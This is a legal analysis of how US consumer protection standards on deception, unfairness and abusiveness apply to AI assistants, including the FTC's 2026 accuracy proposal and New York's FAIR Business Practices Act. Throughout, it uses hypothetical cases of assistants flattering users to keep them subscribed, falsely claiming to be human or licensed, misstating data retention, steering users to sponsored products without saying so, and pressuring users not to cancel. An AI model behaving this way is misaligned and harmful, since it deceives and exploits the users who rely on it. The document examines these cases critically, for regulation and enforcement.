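# Deception, unfairness and abusiveness law as a test for manipulative AI assistants

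## The three legal standards and where each applies

American consumer protection law forbids businesses to deceive their customers, to treat them unfairly and, in some settings, to abuse them. Deception, unfairness and abusiveness are separate legal standards, each with its own test. Congress, state legislatures and enforcement agencies built these tests around advertising, lending and retail. The tests now have to cover a newer product, the AI assistant, which converses with users and answers, advises or acts for them. Assistants include companion chatbots, which people use mainly for company. The company that offers an assistant, its provider, is legally responsible for the assistant's conduct. An assistant can persuade, flatter or confuse users in ways that earn its provider money, and anyone judging that conduct or writing rules against it must first know which standard applies.

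Suppose a woman pays 20 dollars a month for an assistant and has barely opened it since the spring. She asks it whether to keep the paid plan. The assistant tells her that her questions are among the most thoughtful it gets, that she has grown remarkably as a thinker, and that the free version would be a waste of a mind like hers. She keeps paying, so the praise brings in 20 dollars a month. The reply doesn't misstate the price, and she could cancel in two clicks. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

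### Three tests for one reply

Deception is a statement, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably about something that matters to their choice. Congress outlawed "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in 1938 but defined neither adjective, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) 2023 *Policy Statement on Abusive Acts or Practices*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, set out its test for deception in a 1983 letter to Congress. An enforcer does not have to prove intent to mislead. In the subscription case, the doubtful claim is that the woman's questions are among the most thoughtful the assistant gets. It sounds like a factual comparison, it probably has no basis, and she may have stayed because of it. A provider would reply that a reasonable customer would not take a compliment as fact.

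Conduct is unfair when it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh. The FTC described its approach in a 1980 letter, and Congress wrote the test into the Federal Trade Commission Act in 1994, as section 5(n). An enforcer must prove every part. The subscriber's loss of 20 dollars a month is small, but the total grows with the number of users who get the same treatment. It is harder to show that she could not reasonably avoid the loss. The provider will argue that she could have cancelled, unless the flattery took that option away from her.

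Abusiveness is the newest standard. Congress created it in the Consumer Financial Protection Act of 2010, part of the Dodd-Frank reforms, and this time included a definition, at 12 U.S.C. 5531(d). A business can violate the standard in two ways. The first is to materially interfere with a consumer's ability to understand a term or condition of the product, for instance by hiding the term, crowding it out or making it confusing. The second is to take unreasonable advantage of any of three circumstances: the consumer doesn't understand the material risks, costs or conditions of the product, can't protect their own interests in choosing or using it, or reasonably relies on the business to act in their interests. Reasonable reliance describes the subscriber best, since she asked for advice and may have had good reason to expect that it was for her benefit.

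The table sets out what a government enforcer has to prove under each standard.

| Standard | A misleading message? | Injury? | Intent? | A gain to the business? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Yes, on a point that matters to the choice | No separate proof | No | No |
| Unfairness | No | Yes: substantial, not reasonably avoidable, and greater than the benefits | No | No |
| Abusiveness by material interference | Not as such, but the conduct must impede understanding of a term or condition | No separate proof | No, though it is good evidence | No |
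| Abusiveness by unreasonable advantage | No | No separate proof | The statute does not mention it | Yes, in money or otherwise |

The entries on abusiveness follow the CFPB's 2023 reading, under which Congress presumed abusive conduct to be harmful. An enforcer therefore need not prove substantial injury, and the advantage can be market share or reputation as well as revenue. The same conduct can also violate more than one standard. In the subscription case, the abusiveness standard lets an enforcer ask what the provider gained from the woman's trust without first finding a false statement or a large loss.

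### Why Congress added "abusive"

The proposal for a third standard predates the 2008 financial crash. In June 2007 Sheila Bair, who chaired the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, testified before the House Financial Services Committee. Bair (2007) wrote in *Improving Federal Consumer Protection in Financial Services* that credit had become so complex that even sophisticated consumers often had trouble working out what an option would cost them. Overdraft programmes typically charged at least 20 to 35 dollars each time, which could amount to an annual rate above 1,000 percent on a small, short overdraft.

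Disclosure was the usual remedy, and Bair doubted that it was working. She said companies sometimes wrote disclosures to guard against liability, which could obscure the information customers needed. One committee member said that he and the chairman, both law school graduates, could not understand the disclosures either, according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript of the hearing.

In a passage that the CFPB quotes, Bair told the committee that unfairness "can be a restrictive legal standard". She suggested that Congress consider adding the word "abusive", which already appeared in a federal mortgage law, and called it "a more flexible standard". She may have found the unfairness test restrictive because a borrower who signed after receiving a disclosure, even an unreadable one, looks on paper like someone who could have avoided the harm.

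The crash built support for the proposal. Mortgage lenders had made loans that borrowers could not repay and immediately sold them to investors, so a lender could profit from a loan that was bound to fail. According to the CFPB, Congress concluded that agencies had enforced the older bans too narrowly to stop this. The Senate report of April 2010 said the new word would let the bureau reach "practices where providers unreasonably take advantage of consumers". Under that phrase, the wrong is profiting from another person's weak position. A company that earns the same from a subscription whether or not the customer gets anything from it has a mild form of the same incentive.

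### The federal ban covers only finance

Congress wrote section 5531(d) as a limit on the CFPB, which may declare an act abusive in connection with a consumer financial product or service only if the act fits one of the forms described above. A companion section makes abusive conduct unlawful for "covered persons", broadly the companies that offer such products or services, and for their service providers. This covers loans, bank accounts and debt collection, but not a monthly subscription to a general-purpose assistant. Federal abusiveness law therefore doesn't protect the subscriber, even if the assistant's conduct fits the statutory definition.

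If an assistant in a lender's app flatters a borrower into renewing an expensive loan, the conduct concerns a consumer financial product, so the whole test applies. A general assistant that recommends credit cards for a commission is a harder case, because an enforcer would first have to show that the provider was offering a financial service or working for a company that was.

Enforcement follows the same division. The FTC is the federal enforcer for most businesses outside finance, and it can act against deception and unfairness. In a few areas it can go further. For example, Congress told it to write rules against "abusive" telemarketing. Within finance, Congress gave power over these practices to the CFPB, the federal banking agencies and the states. Neither federal statute lets consumers themselves sue over these practices, but they can complain to an agency or turn to state law.

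### Federal guidance, issued and withdrawn

The definition leaves much unclear, especially the point at which an advantage becomes unreasonable. The CFPB has twice published its views on abusiveness and later withdrawn them.

The CFPB issued its *Statement of Policy Regarding Prohibition on Abusive Acts or Practices* (2020) because it worried that the vagueness of the abusiveness standard would deter companies from offering lawful and useful products. By then the bureau had brought 32 enforcement actions with an abusiveness claim, and 30 of them also alleged unfairness or deception, often over the same conduct. The bureau found it difficult to identify facts that only the abusiveness standard would cover. Courts had done little to clarify the standard. Many cases had ended in consent orders, which are settlements with an enforcer that bind the company but set no court precedent, and the few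 reported rulings all came from federal district courts. At a symposium in June 2019, most of the eight outside experts urged the bureau to clarify the standard, while others thought the statute was clear enough or preferred to wait for more case law.

If abusiveness claims nearly always accompany an unfairness or deception claim, as the figure of 30 out of 32 suggests, then users of assistants outside finance lose less protection than it seems without an abusiveness standard. But government lawyers usually file every charge that fits, which could also explain the pattern, and the filings do not show that the unfairness or deception claims would have succeeded alone. An abusiveness claim would make a difference in a dispute like the subscription case, where both of the other claims look weak.

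In its 2020 statement, the bureau told companies how it meant to use its discretion on some of these issues. It rescinded that statement in March 2021, after a change of administration. Two years later, it issued the policy statement quoted above, which summarises dozens of government actions and explains each element of the test with examples. Under the newer statement's broad view, a company can be liable, for instance, for exploiting a misunderstanding that it did nothing to create.

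The bureau, under new leadership again, withdrew that statement in May 2025. The CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report Spring 2025* counts nearly 70 withdrawn guidance documents and nearly 20 dropped enforcement actions, and presents the bureau's deregulatory programme as a reversal of "regulatory overreach". A year later, the U.S. House of Representatives' joint resolution *Providing for congressional disapproval under chapter 8 of title 5* (2026) proposed to cancel the withdrawal of the abusiveness statement.

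The 2023 statement is no longer in force, although its text is still on the bureau's website. It never bound the courts, and its withdrawal did not change the statute. The analysis of abusiveness in later sections relies on it only because it is the fullest account of how the test works, and a court could accept or reject its reading.

The CFPB may clarify the statutory language on unfair, deceptive and abusive practices through a rulemaking. According to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a legal blog, the bureau's *Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists this possible rulemaking among the work it expected to consider between January and November 2026. The bureau put it at the pre-rule stage, before any draft text, and expected a first step in November 2026. A final rule would carry more weight than either policy statement, because it would bind companies and later leaders could undo it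 only through another rulemaking.

Some members of Congress want to rewrite the definition itself. Representative Andy Barr introduced a bill on 31 August 2026 with nearly 30 Republican co-sponsors, as the ABA Banking Journal's *House Republicans introduce bill to rein in CFPB* (2026) reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Consumer Financial Protection Accountability and Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would make these changes:

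- Material interference would have to be intentional.
- A consumer's inability to protect their own interests would drop out of the definition.
- Lack of understanding and reasonable reliance, which are now alternatives, would both have to be present, and the reliance would have to rest on something the company did or said to invite it.
- Substantial injury would mean "concrete and quantifiable harm". Emotional impact would not count unless it came with material financial or functional impairment.
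- The bureau could bring no abusiveness case until a rule defining the term took effect, and after that it could not plead abusiveness and an older standard as alternatives over the same activity.

The bill also adds the injury test from unfairness to abusiveness, but the provision is loosely drafted. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) summarises it as making conduct abusive only if it risks substantial injury. Under the bill's text, however, conduct "shall be considered abusive if" it causes such injury, which a court could read as an extra route to liability. On the committee's reading, abusiveness would add little to unfairness. If a lender's assistant charmed a borrower into a bad loan, the bureau would have to prove the elements of unfairness, the standard that Bair found restrictive in 2007.

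### New York applies the test to any business

The subscriber has a better chance if New York law covers her case. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the FAIR Business Practices Act on 19 December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *New York enacts the FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026). The act rewrote section 349 of the state's General Business Law, which had banned only deceptive practices. Since 17 February 2026 the section has also banned unfair and abusive practices, and the attorney general can act against these without showing that they deceived anyone, as Skadden's *Businesses Beware* (2026) notes. The National Law Review's examples of conduct linked to the wider law include taking advantage of customers with limited English and obscuring prices.

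The New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025) copies the federal definition of abusiveness almost word for word, including both forms and the three circumstances. The changes all widen its reach. It replaces "consumer" with "person" and "consumer financial product or service" with "product or service", and it covers reliance on anyone who engages in the practice, whether or not they sell financial products. A subscription to an assistant is a service, so New York law can be used to raise the question of whether the provider took unreasonable advantage of the woman's reliance on its advice. No one can raise that question under federal law. The section uses the federal test for unfairness and does not define deception.

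Hochul had signed the act on the understanding that the legislature would correct it, and she signed the corrections, known as a chapter amendment, on 27 March 2026. *Senate Bill S8811* (New York State Senate, 2026) records her signature, and the companion bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Assembly, 2026), contains the full text. *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices* (Cubita and Turetsky, 2026) explains each change. The amendment repealed *Purpose and intent of article* (New York State Senate, 2025), a clause in which the legislature had called the old deception-only law insufficient. It removed a provision that would have counted injury to persons other than consumers as a ground for unfairness. It also extended from five business days to ten calendar days the notice that the attorney general must normally give before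 suing. It did not change the abusiveness wording. The State Senate's December 2025 copy of section 349 predates these corrections, so anyone quoting it should check it against the amendment.

For assistants, the amendment's most important correction was to restore a limit that the original act would have lifted for the attorney general. Courts had long confined section 349 to "consumer-oriented" conduct, meaning conduct that affects the public at large and not just the parties to a private dispute. An odd reply to a single subscriber might therefore fall outside the section, but a trained behaviour that appears whenever users ask about cancelling looks much more like conduct towards the public.

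Only the attorney general can enforce the bans on unfair and abusive conduct. The remedies are a court order to stop the practice and restitution of the money it brought in. The section lets the attorney general pursue companies outside New York that do business there, which matters because many large providers are based elsewhere. It also covers New York companies whose customers live in other states. Cubita and Turetsky write that the act "purportedly" authorises such suits, which suggests that this power could be challenged.

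A private person can sue only over deception, and only if the deception injured them. They can ask for an order against the practice and for their actual damages or 50 dollars, whichever is greater. If the violation was wilful or knowing, the court may raise the award to as much as three times the actual damages, up to 1,000 dollars. It may also award attorney's fees to any plaintiff who wins. The subscriber therefore cannot sue on her best theory, that the provider exploited her reliance. She would have to persuade the attorney general to bring that case, or sue over the flattery as a misleading statement, despite the weaknesses of that claim.

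Even against the attorney general, a business has a complete defence under section 349 if its practice is subject to, and complies with, the rules and statutes that the FTC or any other federal agency administers, as the agency or the federal courts interpret them. The chapter amendment did not change this. A provider could argue that its assistant is subject to the FTC Act, that the act bans only deception and unfairness, and that a flattering reply complies if it is neither deceptive nor unfair. If a court agreed, the abusiveness ban would add almost nothing to existing federal prohibitions outside finance.

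The attorney general would answer that the legislature cannot have meant to add a ban and cancel it in the same section, and that the defence is meant for a business that follows a federal rule on the particular practice at issue. That reading makes better sense of the 2025 act, but the defence's wording does not clearly require it, and a provider with money at stake has good reason to argue for the literal reading.

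Federal changes could also affect how New York's courts interpret the state's law. Hochul's approval memorandum, quoted by Cubita and Turetsky, says that "unfair" and "abusive" were to be "interpreted in a manner consistent with federal law". If the CFPB or Congress narrows the federal test, providers will ask New York's courts to follow. They would have to overcome the text of the state's law, which keeps the 2010 wording and doesn't require intent or injury.

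At least two other states have their own bans on abusive conduct. Maryland added the word "abusive" to its general Consumer Protection Act in 2018, so its ban also extends beyond finance. California's Consumer Financial Protection Law of 2020 forbids abusive practices only in financial products and services, so it would not cover an ordinary assistant subscription. Attorneys general in every state can also enforce the federal ban under section 1042 of the 2010 act, but that ban is limited to finance as well.

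## Testing what an assistant says or leaves out for deception

Abusiveness law covers an ordinary assistant subscription in only a few states, so a case against a provider usually starts with deception. Enforcers still use the test from the FTC's (1983) *Policy Statement on Deception*, adopted over two commissioners' dissents. They identify the message that a statement, omission or practice conveys and ask how a consumer acting reasonably would understand it. Then they ask whether the message is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choice of a product or conduct regarding it.

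### Finding the message

When a company makes an express claim, the words themselves establish its meaning. For an implied claim, the FTC considers the whole document, how its phrases are placed together and the nature of the transaction. If the meaning is still unclear, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable people infer the claim from what they saw. Throughout, it looks for the net impression, which is the overall message of the advertisement or sale and can be false even if every sentence is true.

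The FTC considers the entire "course of dealing" when it judges the overall impression, which makes the test well suited to conversations. A cautious sentence in an assistant's tenth reply may do little to correct the impression left by nine confident replies. Fine print may not correct a false headline either, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A seller who uses deception to make first contact can break the law even if the buyer later learns the truth.

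Leaving out information can also be deceptive, but a company doesn't have to volunteer everything a customer would like to know. The FTC treats an omission as deceptive when the missing information was needed to keep a claim, a practice or a reasonable expectation from misleading. In *International Harvester*, a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, the agency's staff argued that offering a product implies a basic level of safety. The commission refused to call pure silence deceptive because that would expand the concept "virtually without limits" (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). An assistant that recommends a laptop without disclosing that the maker paid for the recommendation has told a half-truth, whereas failing to mention a cheaper rival is probably pure silence.

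### The reasonable audience

A company isn't liable for every misreading. The FTC quotes an old decision about the few people who might believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. The FTC adds in an endnote that misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough, but it gives no percentage. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyre advertisements, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement misled 10 or 15 percent of buyers. By that standard, a companion chatbot's claim could be deceptive even if nearly nine in ten users weren't misled.

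If a company aims a practice at a particular group, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would react. Its example is a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims. When advertising is aimed at doctors, the FTC takes their greater knowledge into account. A companion app marketed to teenagers therefore has to be clear to an ordinary teenager.

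Assistants also adapt to the person they are talking to. When a man has just described his wife's death, the assistant's reply is aimed at a widower more precisely than an advertisement could be. An enforcer could argue that the reply should be judged by how a reasonable person in recent mourning would take it. A provider would object that a single conversation doesn't target a group, since the FTC had advertising campaigns and sales pitches in mind in 1983. That objection is weaker if the provider built the assistant to detect and respond to grief.

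An enforcer need not prove intent or show that anyone was in fact misled. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, calls it well settled that motive is irrelevant. Enforcers therefore don't have to decide whether software can have intentions. Evidence of a provider's intent still helps, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the company intended to convey it.

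### Whether the message matters to the choice

The FTC presumes that express claims and intentional implied claims are material. It also presumes materiality when the company knew, or should have known, that a claim was false or that an ordinary customer would need information the company left out. Claims about health, safety, cost or a product's central characteristics are usually material too. For anything else, the FTC may need evidence, such as a survey, credible testimony or a higher price for products with the advertised feature. It treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept", because a customer who would have chosen differently without the deception has already been injured.

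### A false claim to be human or licensed

Suppose a man who has talked to a companion chatbot every night for a month asks whether a real person is typing, and it answers yes. The claim is express, so its meaning isn't in doubt. The provider will argue that no reasonable user would believe it, since the sign-up screen calls the product an AI. But the man asked because he wasn't sure, and the FTC warns that pro forma disclaimers may not cure a deceptive message. The defence would be much stronger if he had set up a role-play in which the chatbot was a sailor, because he would then know that the answer was part of the fiction. Materiality is easy to show, because few characteristics of a companion product are as central as whether it is a person.

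A chatbot that calls itself a licensed therapist makes a claim on a matter of health that anyone can check against a register. In January 2025, the FTC issued an order against DoNotPay over similar, allegedly deceptive claims about an AI "robot lawyer", according to Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog. That case concerned the company's own claims about its product. If an assistant invents a licence in conversation, the provider may reply that it never approved the words. Because the test doesn't require intent, the provider would have to argue that the assistant's statement was not the provider's representation at all. That argument is awkward for a company that offers the assistant to the public to answer questions.

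### A false assurance about a fact

A woman is about to upload a letter from her doctor and asks the assistant how long the provider keeps files. It tells her that the provider deletes them when the chat ends, but the provider keeps them for 30 days. The answer is an express claim about the product, it affects whether she uploads the letter, and she has little reason to doubt it. An honest mistake is no defence under the 1983 test. The provider can point to a general warning that replies may contain errors, but such a warning does little to correct a specific answer.

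The test is harder to apply to facts about the rest of the world. Suppose a man asks whether a used car's model was ever recalled by its maker, the assistant wrongly says no, and he buys the car. The answer was false and affected his decision to buy, so on a literal reading it meets the test. But the provider doesn't sell cars, and one wrong answer among millions looks more like a defect in the assistant than a sales claim. A court might also treat the answer as ordinary speech, which gets stronger constitutional protection than advertising.

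An enforcer would do better to look at the provider's promises about the assistant. If the provider advertised dependable recall checks without evidence for the claim, this would be a conventional deception case. Sayyed, who opposes much of the FTC's newer thinking on AI, accepts that ordinary deception analysis applies when a company makes a checkable claim about its system's abilities that it cannot support.

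### A recommendation shaped by a hidden sponsor

Suppose a runner asks for the best shoe for flat feet, and the assistant names a brand whose maker pays the provider for each sale. This is steering, which means directing a user towards an option that serves the provider or a third party, without the user knowing. Everything the assistant says about the shoe may be true, but it falsely implies that it chose the shoe because of the runner's feet.

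The law on hidden advertising already covers similar conduct. Under the FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*, an advertisement's format can itself mislead. Social media influencers must disclose a "material connection" with a brand, such as payment or free products, as Dickinson notes in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2025). The FTC (2016) limited its policy on formats to commercial speech, which easily includes a recommendation that earns a commission.

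How users read the recommendation depends partly on the provider's other practices. If the assistant labels some suggestions as sponsored, an unlabelled one implies that nobody paid for it. Materiality should be easy to show, because a provider that takes money for a recommendation should know that an ordinary shopper would want to be told. The quality of the shoe doesn't matter to this test. She might have chosen it anyway, but she would probably have compared it with others first. Whether the provider also took unreasonable advantage of her reliance is a separate question under the abusiveness standard.

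### When praise counts as a factual claim

A man shows an assistant a dull draft of his first novel. The assistant calls it extraordinary, and he buys an upgraded plan with publishing tools. The FTC generally does not pursue puffery, meaning exaggeration that ordinary consumers do not take seriously. It also generally does not pursue claims about taste and other subjective matters, or correctly stated opinions if consumers understand their source and limits. Calling a novel "extraordinary" could fall under any of these exceptions.

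A company can lose this protection. One seller called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and argued that nobody would take the phrase literally. The FTC rejected the argument because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable. The FTC also acts against opinions that the speaker doesn't honestly hold, that misstate the speaker's qualifications or the basis for the opinion, or that the listener reasonably takes as implied statements of fact. Most cases of praise depend on the wording and the setting, as these possible replies to the novelist show.

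| Reply | Likely treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "What a wonderful voice you have." | Opinion or puffery | It gives the reader nothing to check. |
| "This is stronger than most published first novels." | Open to dispute | It sounds like a comparison, but many readers would discount it. |
| "I compared it with 500 recent first novels, and it ranks in the top 5 percent." | Factual claim | The comparison either took place or it didn't. |
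| "Yes, it is ready to send to agents," after he asks for a frank assessment | Possibly an implied factual claim | He asked for a judgement to act on, and the reply implies that the assistant made one. |

A subscriber whose assistant told her that her questions were better than most users' has a stronger argument for deception than a novelist who is only told that his book is "wonderful", because an assistant normally cannot see other users' questions. The provider's marketing also matters. A compliment from a general chatbot is easy to discount, but one from a tool sold as a professional manuscript editor looks much more like an assessment.

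The rule about honestly held opinions is awkward to apply to software. An enforcer could avoid arguing about whether an assistant has opinions by submitting the same chapters several times, sometimes as the user's own work and sometimes as a stranger's. If the chapters score 9 out of 10 as the user's work and 4 as a stranger's, the higher score isn't simply a measure of quality. The provider could reply that human teachers are also gentler with the person in front of them, but that would explain a kinder tone rather than a five-point difference in scores.

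False praise is legally deceptive only if it affects a choice about a product. The praise meets that requirement if it led the novelist to buy the upgrade. If it only made him happy, there is no case. If it led him to stop revising and send the book out too early, an enforcer could argue that relying on the assistant's feedback is conduct regarding the product he was using. That argument is plausible for a paid editing tool but rather strained for casual conversation.

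### The FTC's proposal on suppressing accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the deception test to the aims that providers build into their AI systems. The FTC (2026) described its target as companies that distort outputs for "undisclosed ideological objectives". The commission approved the proposal, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for comment by 2 votes to 0. An executive order of December 2025 had given the FTC 90 days to explain when the FTC Act overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful" AI outputs, and the statement came out almost four months after that deadline.

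Under this theory, companies that market AI systems as tools for solving problems have implicitly promised that these systems aim to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers have learned to trust the systems with questions about health, money and relationships. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, the FTC cites one developer's finding that users accept outputs without checking them further more than 90 percent of the time. The FTC concludes that users reasonably expect a system to pursue the objective they set, which usually includes accuracy. A company that steers outputs towards a different objective that users don't expect is therefore likely to deceive them unless it adequately discloses this. "Steer" is broader here than in the shoe example, because it covers any hidden aim and not just a commercial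 one.

The FTC accepts that a user may want something other than accuracy, such as entertainment, according to a passage quoted in IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems*. It also accepts that systems pursue several objectives at once, and that this often matches what consumers expect. It exempts limits that a provider imposes for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

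The theory does not cover honest errors. The FTC distinguishes deliberate design from "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits. In the used-car example, a provider that tried to train its assistant to report recalls correctly and failed would be safe under this proposal, but one that trained it to play down recalls by a business partner would not.

A provider can avoid liability by disclosing what it is doing. According to a short text credited to the FTC in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the disclosure must make clear that the company prioritises objectives other than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect. It must be persistent and prominent, so a line in the terms of service is not enough. Steptoe notes that the FTC gives little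 guidance on what disclosure would be adequate in practice.

The proposal's political target is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The original act, which the legislature replaced in May 2026, required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems. The FTC argues that liability for discriminatory outcomes pushes companies to alter accurate outputs, that doing so without disclosure deceives users, and that complying with state law is no excuse. It also argues that federal law impliedly overrides state law where the two conflict.

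This last argument is weak even on the FTC's own premises, because the FTC says that an adequate disclosure prevents deception, and a company can follow Colorado's law and tell users that it does. Sayyed and Moriarty both make this point. *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, from the consumer law group NCLC, also disputes the assumption that removing bias makes a system less accurate.

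The Federal Register still listed the FTC's policy statement as a proposal on 31 August 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have finalised it since. Even a final statement would not bind companies or the courts.

### Objections to the implied promise

Sayyed makes the most detailed case that the FTC has departed from its own 1983 test. The FTC takes slogans from different companies, such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket", and infers from them a single promise by the whole industry. Sayyed regards the slogans as puffery and argues that if the FTC thinks consumers hear such a promise, it should produce surveys or testimony for each company. The 90 percent figure may show that people rely on outputs, but it doesn't show what they believe about how companies train their systems.

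He is right about the slogans. The FTC could still argue that the promise comes from the product itself, since it said in 1983 that selling a product implies that the product is fit for its purpose. People use an assistant to get answers, and one trained to slant its answers is less fit for that. But in *International Harvester*, the FTC warned against inferring too much from the mere sale of a product. A survey showing that users expect candid answers would give the theory much stronger support, and it would not be hard to commission one.

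Sayyed also objects that the FTC presumes materiality too readily. In 1983 the FTC promised "special caution" with implied claims that aren't presumed material. It also said it would hesitate to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that consumers can easily judge, because their sellers depend on repeat business. Many assistants are cheap and used daily. But Sayyed concedes that users may plausibly care about a hidden agenda, and that some outputs are harder to evaluate than others. People often ask an assistant because they can't judge the answer themselves, so repeat business is a poor safeguard here. It may even encourage flattery, since users who enjoy praise have a reason to come back.

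His last objection is that the FTC doesn't define "accuracy". A question about a marriage or a persuasive essay has no single best answer. He would limit the theory to what an enforcer can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That limit would protect most compliments, although a false claim to have compared 500 novels would still be actionable.

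The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that favours light regulation, also objects to vagueness, complaining that the FTC identifies few practices that would break the law. It found that none of the major providers promises users perfect accuracy. OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%", and Anthropic tells users in its terms to confirm outputs independently.

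These warnings cover honest mistakes, which the FTC already exempts, but they don't disclose that a provider has deliberately biased its assistant's answers. A driver who knows that a satnav is sometimes wrong still doesn't expect it to route him past a paying sponsor's shops. The complaint about vagueness is more convincing when the hidden aim isn't commercial. ICLE also assumes that users can detect the bias when it argues that they can switch to another assistant.

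### The First Amendment objection

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) that the proposal violates the First Amendment. A newly trained language model reproduces patterns in text and is not much use for answering questions. Developers then train it further, often on human judgements about which outputs are better, and those judgements carry values. The groups therefore argue that there is no neutral version for the FTC to protect. They compare developers' choices to editing, which the Supreme Court protected for social media platforms in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). They ask readers to imagine an agency that made newspapers either drop their slant or print a prominent disclaimer about it.

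The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, agrees that developers make editorial choices about what a model should say, but it distinguishes those choices from the use of AI in decisions about hiring, housing or credit. Discrimination in those decisions is conduct, which states may forbid, and users may reasonably expect an AI system to obey the law. The FTC overlooks this distinction when it attacks Colorado.

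The objection is strong when an enforcer would have to decide which political answer is accurate. Sayyed notes that all of the FTC's examples of hidden objectives point in one ideological direction. But *Moody* did not decide how the First Amendment applies to AI training, and the objection has much less force against ordinary commercial falsehoods. The three advocacy groups accept that the FTC may police companies' marketing claims, billing and data practices, and ICLE accepts cases over false advertising. An enforcer can challenge a hidden commission or a false answer about stored files as a commercial deception, without settling a public controversy. A compliment on a novel is closer to protected opinion, unless the provider uses it to sell something.

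Moriarty, who once advised a former FTC chair, reads the FTC as applying deception law to statements about AI models, not to statements by them, which would avoid part of the problem. Under that reading, a company could build a model with any outlook it liked, as long as it didn't promise something else, expressly or by implication.

### Would the theory cover sycophancy?

Moriarty's reading changes what an enforcer would have to prove about flattery. The ordinary test requires the novelist to show that "extraordinary" was a factual claim, but under the FTC's theory he could accept that it was an opinion and challenge the provider's implied promise that the assistant was trying to assess his book. The compliments would then be evidence that the product doesn't work as promised.

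The theory seems to fit, since the novelist asked for an assessment. Providers train assistants partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement and praise highly, so training can reward an assistant for pleasing the user instead of judging the work. If the provider doesn't disclose this, the assistant is pursuing an objective that the user didn't set or expect. The reasoning applies even if the hidden objective isn't ideological, and motive is irrelevant.

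The provider's best defence is the FTC's exception for honest error. The provider would argue that it wanted a helpful assistant and that flattery, much like hallucination, was an unwanted side effect of imperfect training. The FTC wrote the exception for technical limits, and its examples of steering all involve a deliberate aim. A provider that didn't know about the flattery, or was working to remove it, would have a fair claim to the exception.

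That defence weakens once the provider knows about the flattery. Suppose its tests show that a new version praises poor work more than the old one, and that users of the new version renew more often. If the provider releases it for that reason, the flattery has become a design choice. Cases in between are harder, such as when a provider knows about the flattery but releases the version because it is better at everything else. The proposal gives no clear answer for these cases, although the general rule that intent is not required favours the enforcer.

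An assistant that encourages a nervous beginner at her request is doing what she asked. For other users, the FTC's remedy would be disclosure, such as a notice that the assistant tends to overrate users' work. The notice would have to be prominent enough to change how people take the praise, and a small one under a paragraph of effusive praise for a user's talent probably wouldn't be. A provider or an enforcer could test with users how well any notice works.

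An enforcer also does not need the proposal if the provider has made an express promise. A company that advertises "honest feedback" while its own tests show inflated scores has made a specific claim about its product, which the 1983 test already covers. The most important evidence would be the provider's advertisements, its test results and its reasons for releasing the version it did.

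## Testing obstruction and pressure for unfairness: the dark pattern cases

An assistant can wear a user down without saying anything false, for example by answering each request to cancel with another offer, or by replying to a goodnight as if the user were abandoning it. The deception test fits such conduct poorly because the user may understand exactly what is happening. Enforcers can apply the unfairness test instead. The closest precedents are cases about dark patterns, which are interface designs that get people to make choices they did not intend or would not otherwise have made.

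### The three parts of the unfairness test

Under 15 U.S.C. 45(n), unfairness depends on the size of the injury, whether consumers could reasonably have avoided it, and whether benefits outweigh it. The FTC (1980) explained these parts in a letter to two senators who were planning oversight hearings. In the 1970s the agency had used unfairness against whatever it thought violated public policy, which alarmed Congress, according to an FTC speech. By the 1990s the agency had almost stopped using unfairness.

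Under the 1994 statute, public policy can support a finding of unfairness but cannot be the main reason for one. The FTC had already stopped treating unethical conduct as a separate ground. An enforcer therefore can't win by showing only that an assistant's reply was manipulative or in bad taste, and has to show how the reply harmed people.

Substantial injury usually means lost money, and sometimes a risk to health or safety. A small harm can also qualify if it falls on many people, according to a footnote to the 1980 letter. If flattery keeps 100,000 subscribers on a $20-a-month plan two months longer than they would otherwise have stayed, together they lose $4 million. The 100,000 figure would be difficult to prove. An enforcer would need something like a comparison between a flattering version of the assistant and a plainer one.

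Distress is harder to count as an injury. The FTC wrote that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", and gave the example of an advertisement that offends some viewers. It allowed an exception for extreme cases where tangible injury is clearly demonstrated, citing the federal ban on harassing late-night calls by debt collectors. A chatbot that makes a user feel guilty for an evening probably doesn't cause an injury that counts as unfair.

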